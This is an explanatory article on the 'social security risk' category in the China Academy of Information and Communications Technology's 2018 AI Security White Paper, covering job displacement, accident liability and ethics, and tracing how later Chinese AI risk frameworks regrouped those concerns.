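# Social security risk (社会安全风险) in the 2018 AI Security White Paper of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology

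## What is the 2018 white paper, and where does social security risk stand in it?

Social security risk (社会安全风险, *shehui anquan fengxian*) is a category in a Chinese classification of artificial intelligence (AI) risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, set it out in its *AI Security White Paper* (人工智能安全白皮书) of September 2018. The category covers jobs that AI displaces, accidents for which nobody is clearly liable, and disruption of social ethics. "Social security" here means the security of society, not pensions or welfare.

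The white paper lists six categories of risk. Four concern computer networks, data, algorithms and online information. The other two, social security and national security, concern the effects on society and the state when people use AI outside cyberspace.

### CAICT and its paper

In a contribution to the ITU (2025), the United Nations' telecommunications agency, China described CAICT as a think tank and research institute directly under the ministry that works on policy research, standards, testing and consulting. It has more influence than most think tanks. According to New America's *Profile* (2018), CAICT experts contribute to legislation such as the Cybersecurity Law and sit on key working groups of TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. The academy also takes part in the state's security reviews of network products. According to the same profile, CAICT's white papers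 were partly an attempt by the ministry to gain a role in new technologies when several centres of power in the party-state were competing to set standards.

Staff of the academy's Security Research Institute (安全研究所) wrote the 2018 white paper. The bibliography of *人工智能安全(精装版)*, a Chinese book on AI security, credits the institute and dates the paper to 18 September 2018. CAICT's *人工智能数据安全白皮书* (2019), the institute's sequel on AI and data security, describes the 2018 paper as the work of the same project team. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), from a project now at Stanford University, provides excerpts in English but omits the long middle part that goes through the risks one by one.

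The white paper is not binding and can only recommend changes to the law. It closes with eight groups of suggestions for government, companies and universities. For instance, it says that Chinese law does not clearly define the duties of those who design, produce, sell and use AI systems, and it calls for legislation.

CAICT was not in charge of regulating AI. In *Online Symposium*, a set of expert comments on the paper gathered by DigiChina, Triolo and Stix point out that no Chinese body clearly "owned" the oversight of AI at the time, and that CAICT was mainly responsible for information and communications technology. Employment belonged to a different ministry, so the paper's discussion of jobs fell outside CAICT's main field. CAICT does not seem to treat the paper as a foundation for its later work. The preface to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) names four earlier CAICT publications on which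 the report builds, and the 2018 white paper is not one of them.

### The 2017 plan and the first standards paper

The Chinese government had raised the concerns in this category before CAICT wrote about them. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan is about research and industry, but in a passage on the uncertainty that AI brings, the State Council warns that AI may change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social ethics, infringe privacy and challenge the norms of international relations, with far-reaching effects on government, economic security and social stability.

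Later parts of the plan address these worries in more detail. The State Council calls for research into civil and criminal liability for AI applications and for a system of tracing and accountability, and it names self-driving vehicles and service robots as fields that need safety rules soon. It also calls for studies of how AI changes jobs, along with lifelong learning and retraining. The plan therefore already covered work, liability and ethics, but as separate tasks for separate officials. Its warning listed privacy alongside these issues, but the white paper later moved privacy to its category for data.

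A second forerunner came out in January 2018, eight months before CAICT's white paper. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, names the publisher as the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), another think tank under the same ministry as CAICT. CESI's *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）* (2018) lists Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and the Chinese arms of IBM and Intel among its contributors, but not CAICT.

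DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the standardization paper includes the chapter on safety, ethics and privacy. According to the chapter, an AI system makes decisions without further instructions once started, and its designers may be unable to foresee the consequences. The chapter therefore proposes a "principle of liability", under which developers, manufacturers or service providers, and end users should each have defined rights and obligations. It also ties liability to transparency, because nobody can apportion blame for a decision without knowing how the system reached it. The chapter has no passage on employment.

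Legal scholars were drawing up similar lists. 张 and 李 (2018), in *人工智能应用的安全风险及法律防控*, an article on AI's security risks and their legal control, treat unemployment from automated factories and the effect of "emotional robots" on social ethics as security risks, alongside dangers to life and privacy. Since others also identified these problems, CAICT's contribution was to group them under one name and include that category in a general scheme of AI security.

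### Three dimensions, six risks

The scheme has three dimensions, which the authors describe as independent yet interdependent: risks, applications and management.

In the AI Security White Paper, risks are the harm that AI technology and the AI industry may do to cyberspace and society. The paper traces them to the immaturity of the technology (algorithms that nobody can explain, heavy dependence on data) and to its malicious use.

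The white paper's "applications" category covers uses of AI for security. It lists six, including network protection, data management, financial risk control, information censorship and public opinion monitoring. The white paper thus treats censorship as a benefit of AI. "AI security" here means both protection from AI and the use of AI for security, so a foreign reader who assumes only the first meaning will miss half of the paper's subject.

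Management covers the means of controlling the risks and promoting the applications. These include laws, standards, technical monitoring, security assessments, trained staff and what the translators call a "controllable ecology", meaning a domestic AI industry that does not depend on others at its bottlenecks.

The table below defines the six categories of risk, following DigiChina's translation of the 2018 paper. Most of the examples come from the 2019 sequel, which discusses them under data security. The table places them beside the 2018 definitions they fit.

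| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network (网络安全) | Weak points and backdoors in network infrastructure and in the software frameworks for building AI; malicious uses of AI that endanger networks | Security teams at the Chinese companies 360 and Tencent found flaws in TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch, three widely used frameworks |
| Data (数据安全) | Biased training data, tampering, leaks of private data | A leak at a Chinese face-recognition company in February 2019 exposed data on more than 2.5 million people |
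| Algorithm (算法安全) | Faults in design and decision-making; "black box" systems | A Tesla on automatic driving failed to recognise a white truck against a blue sky, and the crash was fatal |
| Information (信息安全) | AI in the spread of information; unsafe content in smart products | A fake video of Mark Zuckerberg spread quickly in June 2019 |
| Social (社会安全) | Structural unemployment, serious effects on ethics and morality, possible harm to personal safety | Machines take over repetitive work, and the workers lack the skills for the jobs that remain |
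| National (国家安全) | Threats to military security and to the security of the political system | Intelligent weapons; targeted false advertising that steers voters |

Structural unemployment, the first item in the social category, is unemployment that persists because workers' skills do not match the jobs on offer.

### From cyberspace to society

The AI Security White Paper groups its first four risk categories as the cyberspace security risks of AI. It then argues in a single sentence that, because AI is merging deeply with the real economy, problems in cyberspace will spread more directly to society, the economy and the country's politics. It concludes that AI security must therefore also include social and national security.

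The Tesla crash shows how an algorithmic fault can physically harm people. An image classifier that mistakes a truck for sky would only mislabel a picture in a photo-sorting program, but the same kind of error can kill someone when the software controls a moving car. Once AI runs vehicles, factories and clinics, a classification of risks that stops at the algorithm omits this harm.

The white paper names "the economy" among the places to which risk spreads, but its scheme has no category for economic security. *人工智能赋能网络攻击的安全威胁及应对策略* (方, 时 and colleagues, 2021), a Chinese study of AI in cyberattacks, lists political, economic, social and defence security separately. The white paper covers the same areas in two categories. National security includes politics and defence, while social security includes unemployment, an economic issue, alongside morals and physical injury.

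### Where society ends and the state begins

In the white paper, national security risk covers only threats to the military and the political system, which may arise from the use of AI in military operations, public opinion and other fields. Elsa Kania, a China specialist at the Center for a New American Security, quotes from the part that the translators omitted, which says that intelligent weapons will make control more remote and strikes more precise, and that AI can be used to build new kinds of strike force. She also notes that the white paper illustrates the coming arms race with American and Russian programmes but does not mention China's own. Social security risk instead concerns workers, people injured by machines, and the shared morals of a population.

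A year later, the same team at CAICT distinguished the categories of risk more sharply in its work on deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI. The team sorted the harms into three categories according to who or what suffers. Faked faces and voices weaken biometric identification, which is a network problem. They also destroy trust between people and can be used for blackmail and false evidence, which the team classed as a threat to ethics and social security. When the fakes show political leaders and inflame public opinion, they threaten national security.

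Kania doubts that the separation can hold in practice. She argues that ideas of societal security are hard to separate from the political setting in which Chinese officials apply them, and that the government will probably treat even structural unemployment as a threat to the regime. The white paper gives her some support, since its last group of suggestions includes steering public opinion after AI accidents to reduce social anxiety, which is a political answer to a safety problem. But for unemployment it proposes changes in education and retraining, and its definition of social security risk does not mention the political system. Kania's claim is better as a forecast of how the state would use the category than as a reading of what the white paper means by it.

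Jessica Cussins Newman of the University of California at Berkeley saw more merit in the category. She wrote in the same symposium that national authorities often neglect AI threats that build up across a whole society, and that a separate heading could help expose them. A third contributor, Maarten Van Horenbeeck, objected that the framework treats privacy only as a matter of leaked data. It doesn't address mass collection or discuss which uses of AI are acceptable from the standpoint of individual rights. His objection also bears on the social category, since surveillance might well count as a harm to society, and the white paper lists some forms of it among AI's useful applications.

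### Anquan and "social security"

Part of the difficulty is that the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, or freedom from accidents, and security, or protection from threats, so translators have to choose each time. DigiChina's version of the white paper translates the word as "security" in "AI security" and as "safety" in "safety management laws". CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) has "security" in its title and "security and safety standards" in its summary. Wu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines*, write "security and safety" as one term with a single abbreviation. The double meaning matters a good deal for the 2018 paper. In English, a car crash is a safety problem and a propaganda campaign is a security problem, but in Chinese both are failures of *anquan*, so a list that contains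 both looks less odd.

*Shehui* (社会) means "society" or "social", so "social security" is a literal translation of *shehui anquan*. Chinese academics also use it. For example, the journal that published 容 and 任 (2023), *人工智能的社会安全风险及其治理路径*, gave the article the English title "The Social Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence and Its Governance Strategies". But most readers of English will think of welfare, for which Chinese has a separate term, *shehui baozhang* (社会保障). Caixin Global's *AI May Worsen Structural Unemployment in China* (2018) used "social security" in the welfare sense in August 2018, weeks before the white paper, when it said that AI would challenge "the social security system". The article was about a report by the China Development Research Foundation, a Chinese policy foundation, and the Chinese text of CDRF (2018) uses *shehui baozhang*. DigiChina's translators avoid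 this confusion by using "societal security".

*Shehui anquan* also had an official meaning well before anyone applied it to AI. When Xi Jinping set out his "holistic" concept of national security in April 2014, he named social security as one of eleven fields, alongside political, military, economic and others. Article 3 of the 2015 National Security Law follows the same doctrine, calling political security the root of national security, economic security its foundation, and military, cultural and social security its safeguards. Chinese law therefore treats social security as part of national security. The white paper lists the two as separate categories, which it can do only because it limits national security to the army and the political system.

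The term also has a legal use in emergency management. The 2007 Emergency Response Law divides public emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and social security incidents (社会安全事件), and the 2024 revision keeps these four classes. The State Council's 2006 national emergency plan classes events such as terrorist attacks, economic security incidents and emergencies involving foreigners as social security incidents, and events such as transport and industrial accidents as accidents. A fatal self-driving car crash would be an accident under this scheme, but the white paper places that kind of harm under social security risk.

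## What does the category contain, and does its reasoning hold?

CAICT defines social security risk in one sentence. In DigiChina's translation, it is the structural unemployment that comes from applying AI in industry, "which will seriously affect ethics and morality" and may even endanger personal safety. The excerpts omit the detailed catalogue of risks, so the evidence of what CAICT meant is the definition and the closing recommendations.

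Read literally, the English sentence means that unemployment damages morals and injures people. The Chinese is more likely a list of three separate harms. Chinese has no relative pronouns, so the "which" is the translators' choice. The recommendations also deal with jobs, injuries and ethics separately, with different remedies, and never connect job loss with bodily injury. In its 2019 sequel on data security, CAICT traces ethical harm to fake recordings that destroy trust, without mentioning unemployment.

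The definition includes harm to personal safety but not liability, which appears only in the recommendations. The phrase "accidents with unclear liability" therefore combines two passages, one about injuries AI may cause and one about a gap in the law on who is liable for them.

### Job displacement

The definition does not explain how AI would cause structural unemployment, but the recommendations imply that it would happen because schools keep training students for work that machines can do, while existing workers' skills go out of date. *人工智能技术对我国就业及收入的影响分析* (Lu and Gui, 2025), an analysis of AI's effect on Chinese jobs and incomes, likewise traces structural unemployment to a mismatch in the supply of labour.

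CAICT proposes two remedies. Universities and vocational schools should gradually reduce, or even abolish, places on courses that lead to replaceable jobs, to prevent "graduation into unemployment". Workers should make lifelong learning a habit, and the state should improve on-the-job training and retraining for those who need new jobs. Both proposals belong to a group of suggestions on personnel, the first half of which addresses the shortage of AI specialists through new AI degrees, larger quotas, company training centres and recruitment abroad. CAICT thus expects the education system to solve both the shortage of AI engineers and the surplus of workers with replaceable skills.

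All of these measures adapt workers to automation, and none limits its pace. CAICT's "main line" is to speed up innovation in AI and its applications, with law and ethics as a safeguard. CAICT does say that regulators should keep the impact of new technology on industry and society within a "controllable range", which could support a limit on automation. But it says this about supervising self-driving cars, service robots and similar products, and does not apply it to employment. In *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业*, Cai Fang (2025), an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues for an option that CAICT omits, which is to use law and policy to steer AI development away from replacing workers. He reasons that using less labour is not the only way to raise productivity.

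Neither the definition nor the recommendations include an estimate of how many jobs are at risk. CAICT's 2019 paper, by the same team, quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee's prediction that within 15 years AI will be technically able to take over 40–50% of jobs, mainly repetitive or scripted work and work with little face-to-face contact. CAICT used the prediction in AI's favour, to show that AI could relieve people of the tedious parts of data security, such as labelling data by hand. It did not connect the figure with the unemployment it had warned about the year before.

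### The August 2018 employment study

Numbers for China were available when the white paper came out. The main report of the China Development Research Foundation's study of AI and employment (Yu and Li, 2018) had appeared a month earlier, in August 2018. The project team surveyed manufacturers in three industrial provinces (Zhejiang, Guangdong and Jiangsu), commissioned background papers from companies and universities, and collected existing forecasts. The table gives the main results from the report's summary.

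| Basis | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own survey | Manufacturers in three provinces | Some firms had cut their workforce by 30–40% in three years |
| Boston Consulting Group model | Finance, 2027 | 9.93 million people employed; major disruption to about 23% of posts; about 390,000 posts cut |
| Background study by Alibaba's research institute | Online retail | AI creates more jobs than it replaces |
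| McKinsey estimate | Whole economy, 2016–2030 | Automation replaces 40–45 million full-time workers; if it moves faster, nearly 100 million people need a new occupation by 2030 |

These results measure different things. The 30–40% figure applies to "some" firms and is not an average. Yu and Li add that companies automated largely because wages were rising fast and workers were scarce, so part of the reduction may have been in jobs firms were struggling to fill.

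The finance model is more precise. It defines a post as replaceable if AI could do at least two-thirds of its working hours. It uses the modellers' 2017 expectations of how AI would spread and projects employment from growth between 2003 and 2014. The 23% comes to about 2.3 million posts, but about a sixth of that number would disappear, so even in this forecast AI can transform a job without eliminating it.

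None of the figures is an estimate of structural unemployment. A bank clerk who is replaced by software and finds other work a month later would count as replaced, but not as structurally unemployed. According to the study's preface, China may face underemployment and a worse distribution of income if workers cannot change and improve their skills. Yu and Li also expect the next ten years to be a "golden window" for AI in China, because a growing service sector can absorb workers while the country's surplus of labour shrinks. Caixin Global's report that AI was expected to exacerbate structural unemployment was blunter than the study's own summary. The study supports CAICT's view that many people will need new skills, but not the flat statement that AI brings structural unemployment.

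Sequoia Capital's China fund, which invests in AI companies, was the project's sole backer, and the researchers drew on visits to companies in its portfolio. The most clearly positive finding on jobs, which concerned online retail, came from the research arm of China's largest online retailer. The results may still be right, but that finding needs confirmation from someone without a stake in it.

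Like CAICT, Yu and Li recommend retraining, but they describe the existing training market as disorderly, short of standards and generally poor in quality. CAICT relies on retraining without asking whether the training system can provide it. Yu and Li also warn against making higher education too vocational and want graduates with broad, transferable abilities, whereas CAICT would adjust enrolment course by course to match the jobs that remain.

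The largest gap in CAICT's recommendations is income support. Yu and Li would extend unemployment insurance to all urban and rural workers and test a basic income in poor villages, cities that have exhausted their natural resources, and places hit hard by industrial change. They also discuss a tax on robots, but consider its ethical and legal basis unsettled. CAICT's closest equivalent is a statement under ethics that all of society should share in the prosperity AI creates. Like CAICT, Yu and Li do not propose slowing automation, but they want AI to go first to services with too few skilled people, such as medicine and education, which would at least influence where it replaces workers and where it fills gaps.

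### Accidents and liability

CAICT says that self-driving cars and intelligent robots are still experimental and may cause accidents because the technology is immature. Its 2019 sequel describes two technical causes of crashes. An attacker can plant false examples in a car's training data, so that the car breaks traffic rules or hits something. A car can also make the wrong decision in a situation that its training data did not cover.

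Liability is hard to assign because so many parties contribute to an AI system. In an April 2019 article on the website of CICPA, China's professional body for accountants, the philosopher Tian Haiping lists developers, manufacturers, operators and telecommunications providers. He says it may be impossible to identify one responsible party after a road or medical accident, so the law needs to designate someone to stand in for the group. In the same article, the legal scholar Guo Rui says machines cannot yet make ethical decisions, although their decisions have ethical consequences. The law normally addresses people and organisations, and Guo wants it to define each party's rights and duties, as the standardization white paper of January 2018 had proposed.

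CAICT calls for legislation covering property damage, personal injury and wider social harm. Pointing out this gap in the law was useful in 2018, but CAICT does not propose a rule for dividing responsibility among designers, producers, sellers and users. Legislators would still have to decide whether a manufacturer pays even when it took all reasonable care, whether the victim must prove that the product was defective, and what happens when a driver ignores a warning.

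CAICT is more concrete about prevention, proposing security standards for AI products, shared libraries of test cases, independent assessment and certification, and trial supervision of self-driving cars, service robots and smart homes. Accidents are the best-argued part of the category because the harm is specific and the measures address its cause.

The proposal to steer public opinion after accidents is harder to reconcile with this, since its stated aim is a relaxed social environment in which industry can develop. An accurate explanation of an accident would help the public, but CAICT wants people to see accidents as a normal stage in a new technology's development, while a court has to ask whether somebody was at fault. If the official explanation comes before the investigation, it could prejudge fault, which is supposed to be decided under the liability law.

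### Social ethics

The ethical part of the category is the vaguest. CAICT predicts serious effects on ethics and morality in its definition, but doesn't name a moral norm that AI would weaken or explain how the damage would occur. It recommends that universities, research institutes and companies set up bodies, under government guidance, to study AI ethics, track AI's effects and write norms that constrain the aims of research and the conduct of designers and developers. It also wants AI to agree with human values, countries to avoid an AI arms race, and governments to work out ethical standards for the whole world to follow.

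It is unclear which ethical harms belong in this category. CAICT's 2019 paper describes a hiring system from the American company Kronos that made it harder for ethnic minorities, women and people with a history of mental illness to find work. It also describes a credit-scoring platform that misjudged immigrants with poor English. CAICT says such systems threaten social fairness and justice, but discusses them as data risks because the bias comes from the training data. Most people would call both cases ethical problems, and nothing in the definition of social security risk excludes them.

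Wang Yanyu (2020) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in *人工智能风险研究*, criticises Chinese research in general for mixing AI risk with ethics. He argues that the two differ in subject and in the kind of control they need, and that people take ethical codes less seriously than law because the codes mostly encourage good conduct without setting clear limits or penalties. One of his examples bears on CAICT's hope of avoiding an arms race. In July 2018, some 2,400 researchers and developers signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later, at talks in Geneva, the United States, Russia and several other countries developing such weapons opposed formal negotiations on fully autonomous ones. Wang's criticism applies less well to accidents, for which CAICT asks for binding legislation as well as norms.

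### Do the three harms belong together?

All three risks affect people outside cyberspace without directly threatening the army or the political system, but they do not share a cause. CAICT traces the risks of AI to immature technology and malicious use. This fits a crash caused by faulty software or blackmail with a faked video, but not unemployment, the first item in the category. An AI system that works reliably can replace more people than one that keeps making mistakes. More mature technology would therefore reduce accidents but probably increase job losses, whereas CAICT's account implies that both would fall.

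The categories also overlap, because CAICT sorts some risks by their origin and others by their victims. If an attacker corrupts a self-driving car's training data and the car kills a pedestrian, the case is both a data risk and a social security risk. This overlap is harmless in a checklist, where listing a danger twice is better than missing it, but it would make it harder for a regulator to count incidents or assign each one to a single department.

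Other Chinese scholars classify AI risks differently. Zhang and Li separate threats to humanity, threats to social ethics and order, and threats to an individual's life, data and privacy. Their scheme would split CAICT's category, because an injury in a car accident would fall in the third group. Wang lists fraud, theft of personal data, deepfakes and terrorist attacks under "social risk", but not unemployment, and he treats fatal crashes as failures of the AI system. CAICT gave no argument for preferring its own grouping to alternatives like these.

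Neither the definition nor the recommendations contain a probability, a severity scale or a threshold, such as how many people would have to lose their jobs, and for how long, before unemployment became a security problem. Experts in the CICPA article wanted a common risk assessment system, with specific and usable indicators, before AI entered daily life on a large scale. CAICT proposes assessments for algorithms and products, but none for the labour market.

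A threshold matters because people often change jobs without endangering anyone's security. CAICT leaves out a link that Yu and Li supply. They describe the fear that mass unemployment could lead to inequality, class division and open conflict. On that reasoning, unemployment becomes a security matter when it is large and lasting enough to threaten social peace. Calling it one earlier might persuade ministries to prepare in time, but it might also encourage officials to treat laid-off workers' complaints, rather than the layoffs, as the danger. The label changes little in the white paper, because CAICT responds to unemployment with ordinary education policy and proposes no early-warning system for layoffs or emergency support for regions that lose many jobs at once.

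The paper's list can fairly be defended as a first inventory, which need not measure the problems it names. Somebody has to name a problem before anyone can collect data on it, and false precision in 2018 would have been worse than none. The same defence covers the recommendations on liability and ethics, which mostly ask for further study. It works less well for the proposal to cut university places. A student who began a four-year degree in 2018 would graduate in 2022, so an official deciding which courses to close would have had to predict which jobs would disappear by then. Even the estimates in the August study were for whole industries or the whole economy, so the official could not have used them to choose courses.

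## Where did the three concerns go in later Chinese risk lists?

None of the main risk lists that CAICT and TC260 issued between 2020 and 2026 keeps jobs, accidents and ethics under one heading. Physical injury moved to the risks of particular applications. Liability became mostly a matter of explaining and tracing what an algorithm did, and ethics became its own category. Jobs were absent for several years and then reappeared as a brief item. All the lists are research papers or voluntary guidance, so they don't legally bind companies.

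### 2019 and 2020: the system comes first

The concern about jobs began to drop out of the lists within a year. In its August 2019 paper on data security, CAICT restates the 2018 scheme in one sentence, naming social security but not listing what it includes. The paper's own three risk categories are data risks that AI systems face, data risks that the use of AI causes, and data governance problems that AI makes worse. Unemployment fits none of them, though a paper about data had little reason to cover it.

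In October 2019, TC260 published a white paper on AI security standards, which CESI (2019) posted on its website. The preface lists national security, ethics, cybersecurity, personal safety and privacy among the public's concerns about AI, but not employment. The white paper concentrates on "the security of AI itself".

CAICT made the same choice in December 2020 and gave a reason for it in *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* (魏, 魏 et al., 2020), an AI security framework. It wrote the framework with Baidu, Tencent, the security company 360 and others, under the guidance of the industry ministry's cybersecurity bureau. The framework covers only "inherent" security, meaning faults in AI infrastructure and design and the loss of control that follows directly from them. It leaves harm to society from misuse or malicious use to the law and regulators. Job loss fits neither category, because it can result from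 a system that works as designed and that its owner uses as intended.

The framework sets six goals for an AI application: lawful and ethical purposes, reliable and controllable functions, trustworthy data, fair decisions, explainable behaviour and traceable incidents. It covers accidents well, with a section on protecting self-driving cars and a recommended mechanism that hands control back to a human when there is danger. Traceability means being able to establish why an incident happened, at what stage and through whose actions, which a court would need to know to decide liability.

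### 2021: responsibility gets its own heading

In January 2021 TC260 issued guidelines on preventing ethical risks in AI as part of its series of practice guides, which explain standards and offer non-binding advice. The guidelines list five types of risk: loss of control, societal, infringement, discrimination and responsibility. The last type covers unclear liability, which the 2018 white paper had raised only in its recommendations.

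*人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), a study of AI ethics by CCID, another think tank under the industry ministry, uses the same five headings. Under its definitions, infringement includes harm to life and health. Responsibility covers the difficulty of deciding who is accountable for harm, and an unfair division of benefits and duties. Societal risk is damage to public order from misuse or abuse of the technology, or from its limits, and CCID's main examples are harmful content, false information, and financial or psychological harm. CCID mentions unemployment only among the causes of societal risk, noting the lack of an effective plan for dealing with it.

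CAICT also gave more space to liability that year. Its *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written with JD Explore Academy, the research arm of the online retailer JD.com, takes stability, explainability and fairness as the core issues and lists "clear responsibilities" among the aims. It recommends commercial AI insurance, which the 2018 recommendations did not. Insurance can pay a victim sooner, but somebody still has to decide whose policy covers the accident. When CAICT later summed up the risks in the 2021 paper, it listed insecure algorithms, opacity, discriminatory data, unclear responsibility and privacy leaks, but left out jobs.

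### 2024: jobs return in two different ways

TC260 published a much longer list on 9 September 2024 in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, or Framework 1.0. The framework divides risks into inherent risks, which come from models, data and AI systems, and application risks, which are grouped as cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks.

Employment has no separate entry among the 26 risks that TC260 describes. The word appears under an ethical risk, "challenging traditional social order", where TC260 warns that AI may change the tools and relations of production, rebuild traditional industries and transform "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". This concerns people's attitudes to work as much as whether they have jobs. The technical measures against ethical risks are screening data and outputs for discrimination, and emergency controls for AI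 in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas, neither of which would help a worker who has lost a job.

Framework 1.0 still uses the phrase "social security", but with a different meaning. Its real-world risk of "inducing traditional economic and social security risks" covers errors, breakdowns and attacks that endanger people, property or economic stability, with self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as examples. This includes the accidents from CAICT's 2018 category but not the unemployment. Liability appears under explainability, and the standardization white paper of January 2018 had already linked the two.

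Three months later, in its December 2024 report on AI risk governance, CAICT returned jobs to its list of risks more explicitly. It separates inherent risks from "derivative" ones, which arise when people use AI, and sorts the derivative risks by whether they affect individuals and organisations, the state and society, or all of humanity. It lists a deep adjustment of the employment structure as a risk to the state and society, and cites the International Monetary Fund's estimate that AI will affect 40% of jobs in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. Like the figures in the August 2018 employment study, these are not forecasts of unemployment.

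This report also includes a method for ranking risks, which the 2018 white paper lacked. CAICT tells companies to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, then give it high, medium or low priority. The consequences to consider are direct financial losses, damage to reputation, compensation and penalties, and effects on social order and ethics. A company that replaces its staff with software normally saves money, so it could count the layoffs as a risk only for their effects on social order and ethics.

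### 2025 and 2026: a category for society

Framework 2.0 appeared on 15 September 2025. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the new version keeps the overall structure of the first, refines the classification of risks and adds principles for grading them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists the categories as inherent, application-based and societal. Framework 1.0 had placed social and ethical effects under applications, so the separate societal category is new, and job loss fits most naturally there. The grading depends on where an AI system is used, on what scale, and how intelligent it is.

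The two frameworks have more weight than a think tank's report. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guided the project, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) expects the non-binding second version to foreshadow technical standards and possibly regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the second version, argues that the regulator keeps its influence through such yearly updates while holding back from new binding rules. If so, leaving a risk out of the frameworks may matter later, when TC260 turns their entries into standards.

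In its January 2026 report, CAICT lists the employment structure alongside ethics and social trust among the things that AI affects as its use spreads through society, but its detailed examples are about other matters. For individuals, it describes emotional dependence on chatbots; for groups, a lawsuit alleging that the American company Workday's hiring software rejected applicants over 40 because of their age; and for society, the spread of false information. The Workday case concerns work, but not the replacement of workers by AI.

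In its discussion of management, CAICT says that the probability of events such as job replacement, or the use of AI in biological and chemical weapons, is hard to calculate, and that industry alone cannot govern ethical challenges such as job replacement and emotional dependence. Both statements are reasonable, but CAICT addresses its framework to industry and does not say which ministry should take over. The voluntary safety commitments it promotes have the same limit. In July 2025, 18 companies reported on their work under six headings: risk management, model security, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and frontier safety research.

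In January 2026, TC260's secretariat released a draft practice guide on the secure application of AI for comment. The named drafters come from broadcasting, transport, health, education, emergency management, banking and the technology industry, and include no labour ministry or trade union.

The table puts the lists in order of date.

| List | Top-level categories | Jobs | Accidents and liability | Ethics |
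|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT, September 2018 | Network, data, algorithm, information, social, national | Social security | Injury in social security; liability in the recommendations | Social security |
| CAICT, August 2019 | Data risks AI faces, causes or makes worse | Not a risk | Crashes from bad data | Bias and deepfakes |
| TC260, October 2019 | Centred on the security of AI itself | Not among the concerns in the preface | Personal safety | Named in the preface |
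| CAICT, December 2020 | Inherent security, with six goals | Outside the scope | Reliability and traceability | Ethical purpose and fairness |
| TC260, January 2021 | Loss of control, societal, infringement, discrimination, responsibility | Societal, at best | Infringement; responsibility | The subject of the whole list |
| CAICT and JD Explore Academy, July 2021 | Stability, explainability, fairness | Not among the risks | Clear responsibilities; insurance | Fairness |
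| TC260, Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Inherent, application | No separate entry; part of "social order" | Real-world risks; explainability | A group within application risks |
| CAICT, December 2024 | Inherent, derivative | Derivative: state and society | Inherent: opaque algorithms | Derivative |
| TC260, Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Inherent, application, societal | Most likely societal | Application; inherent faults | Most likely societal |
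| CAICT, January 2026 | Inherent, derivative | Derivative, without an example | Difficulty of tracing faults | Derivative |

### A robotaxi fleet under four lists

Suppose a company replaces 500 taxi drivers in one city with driverless cars, and one of the cars misjudges a pedestrian's path and injures her.

Under the 2018 white paper, the cases of the drivers and the pedestrian both fall under social security risk. The car's misjudgment is also an algorithm risk. The legislation that CAICT wanted would need to cover who should compensate the pedestrian.

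The 2021 guidelines divide the case into more parts. Under CCID's definitions, the injury is an infringement of the pedestrian's right to life and health, and a dispute between the carmaker, the software supplier and the fleet operator is a responsibility risk. Loss of control also applies if the car behaved in a way its makers could neither foresee nor control. The drivers' job losses are harder to place. Societal risk is the only plausible heading, but it is defined as arising from misuse, abuse or technical limits, and the drivers would lose their jobs even if every car drove perfectly.

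In Framework 1.0, the injury is a real-world risk, and the entry explicitly mentions self-driving. The misjudgment comes under robustness, a model's ability to cope with changing conditions. If engineers cannot reconstruct why the car failed to stop, the case also raises the accountability problem listed under explainability. Framework 1.0 covers the 500 drivers only implicitly, as part of a challenge to the traditional social order.

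Framework 2.0 should treat the injury much as the earlier version does, since it keeps the same structure, but its societal category is a better fit for the drivers' job losses. Its grading would also distinguish a large fleet on public roads from a single car on a test track. A larger fleet displaces more drivers, so a grade based on scale might rise with the number of lost jobs, but that number is not itself a criterion.

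The later lists are more useful to an engineer investigating the crash, because they separate the fault from the injury and suggest a remedy for each. They are less useful to a city government that wants to know the fleet's total effect, because they no longer cover the pedestrian and the drivers together, as the 2018 category did.

### Why the lists changed

One reason is who wrote the later lists and for whom. CAICT's 2024 and 2026 reports offer companies a procedure for managing risk, whereas its 2018 paper was also meant for other readers. TC260 writes standards, which can specify how a developer should clean training data but can hardly set the number of drivers a taxi company should keep.

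The technology also changed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and invented facts, harmful text and manipulated prompts became everyday problems that developers could test for. CAICT reports that, in its own tests, language models invented content in more than 10% of outputs and models that also handle images or sound did so in more than 30%, but it has no comparable figure for effects on jobs. Half of the 26 risks in Framework 1.0 are inherent to the technology, and several of the rest concern content.

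A risk's inclusion in the later lists probably depends more on whether a model's developer can reduce it than on whether it can be measured. Weapons-related knowledge entered the lists although CAICT considers its misuse as hard to quantify as job replacement. The 2018 paper had covered AI in weapons under national security, and Framework 1.0 adds the danger that AI could help people without expertise to design or obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Developers can act on this danger, and TC260 tells them to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of training data and to trace how customers use their systems.

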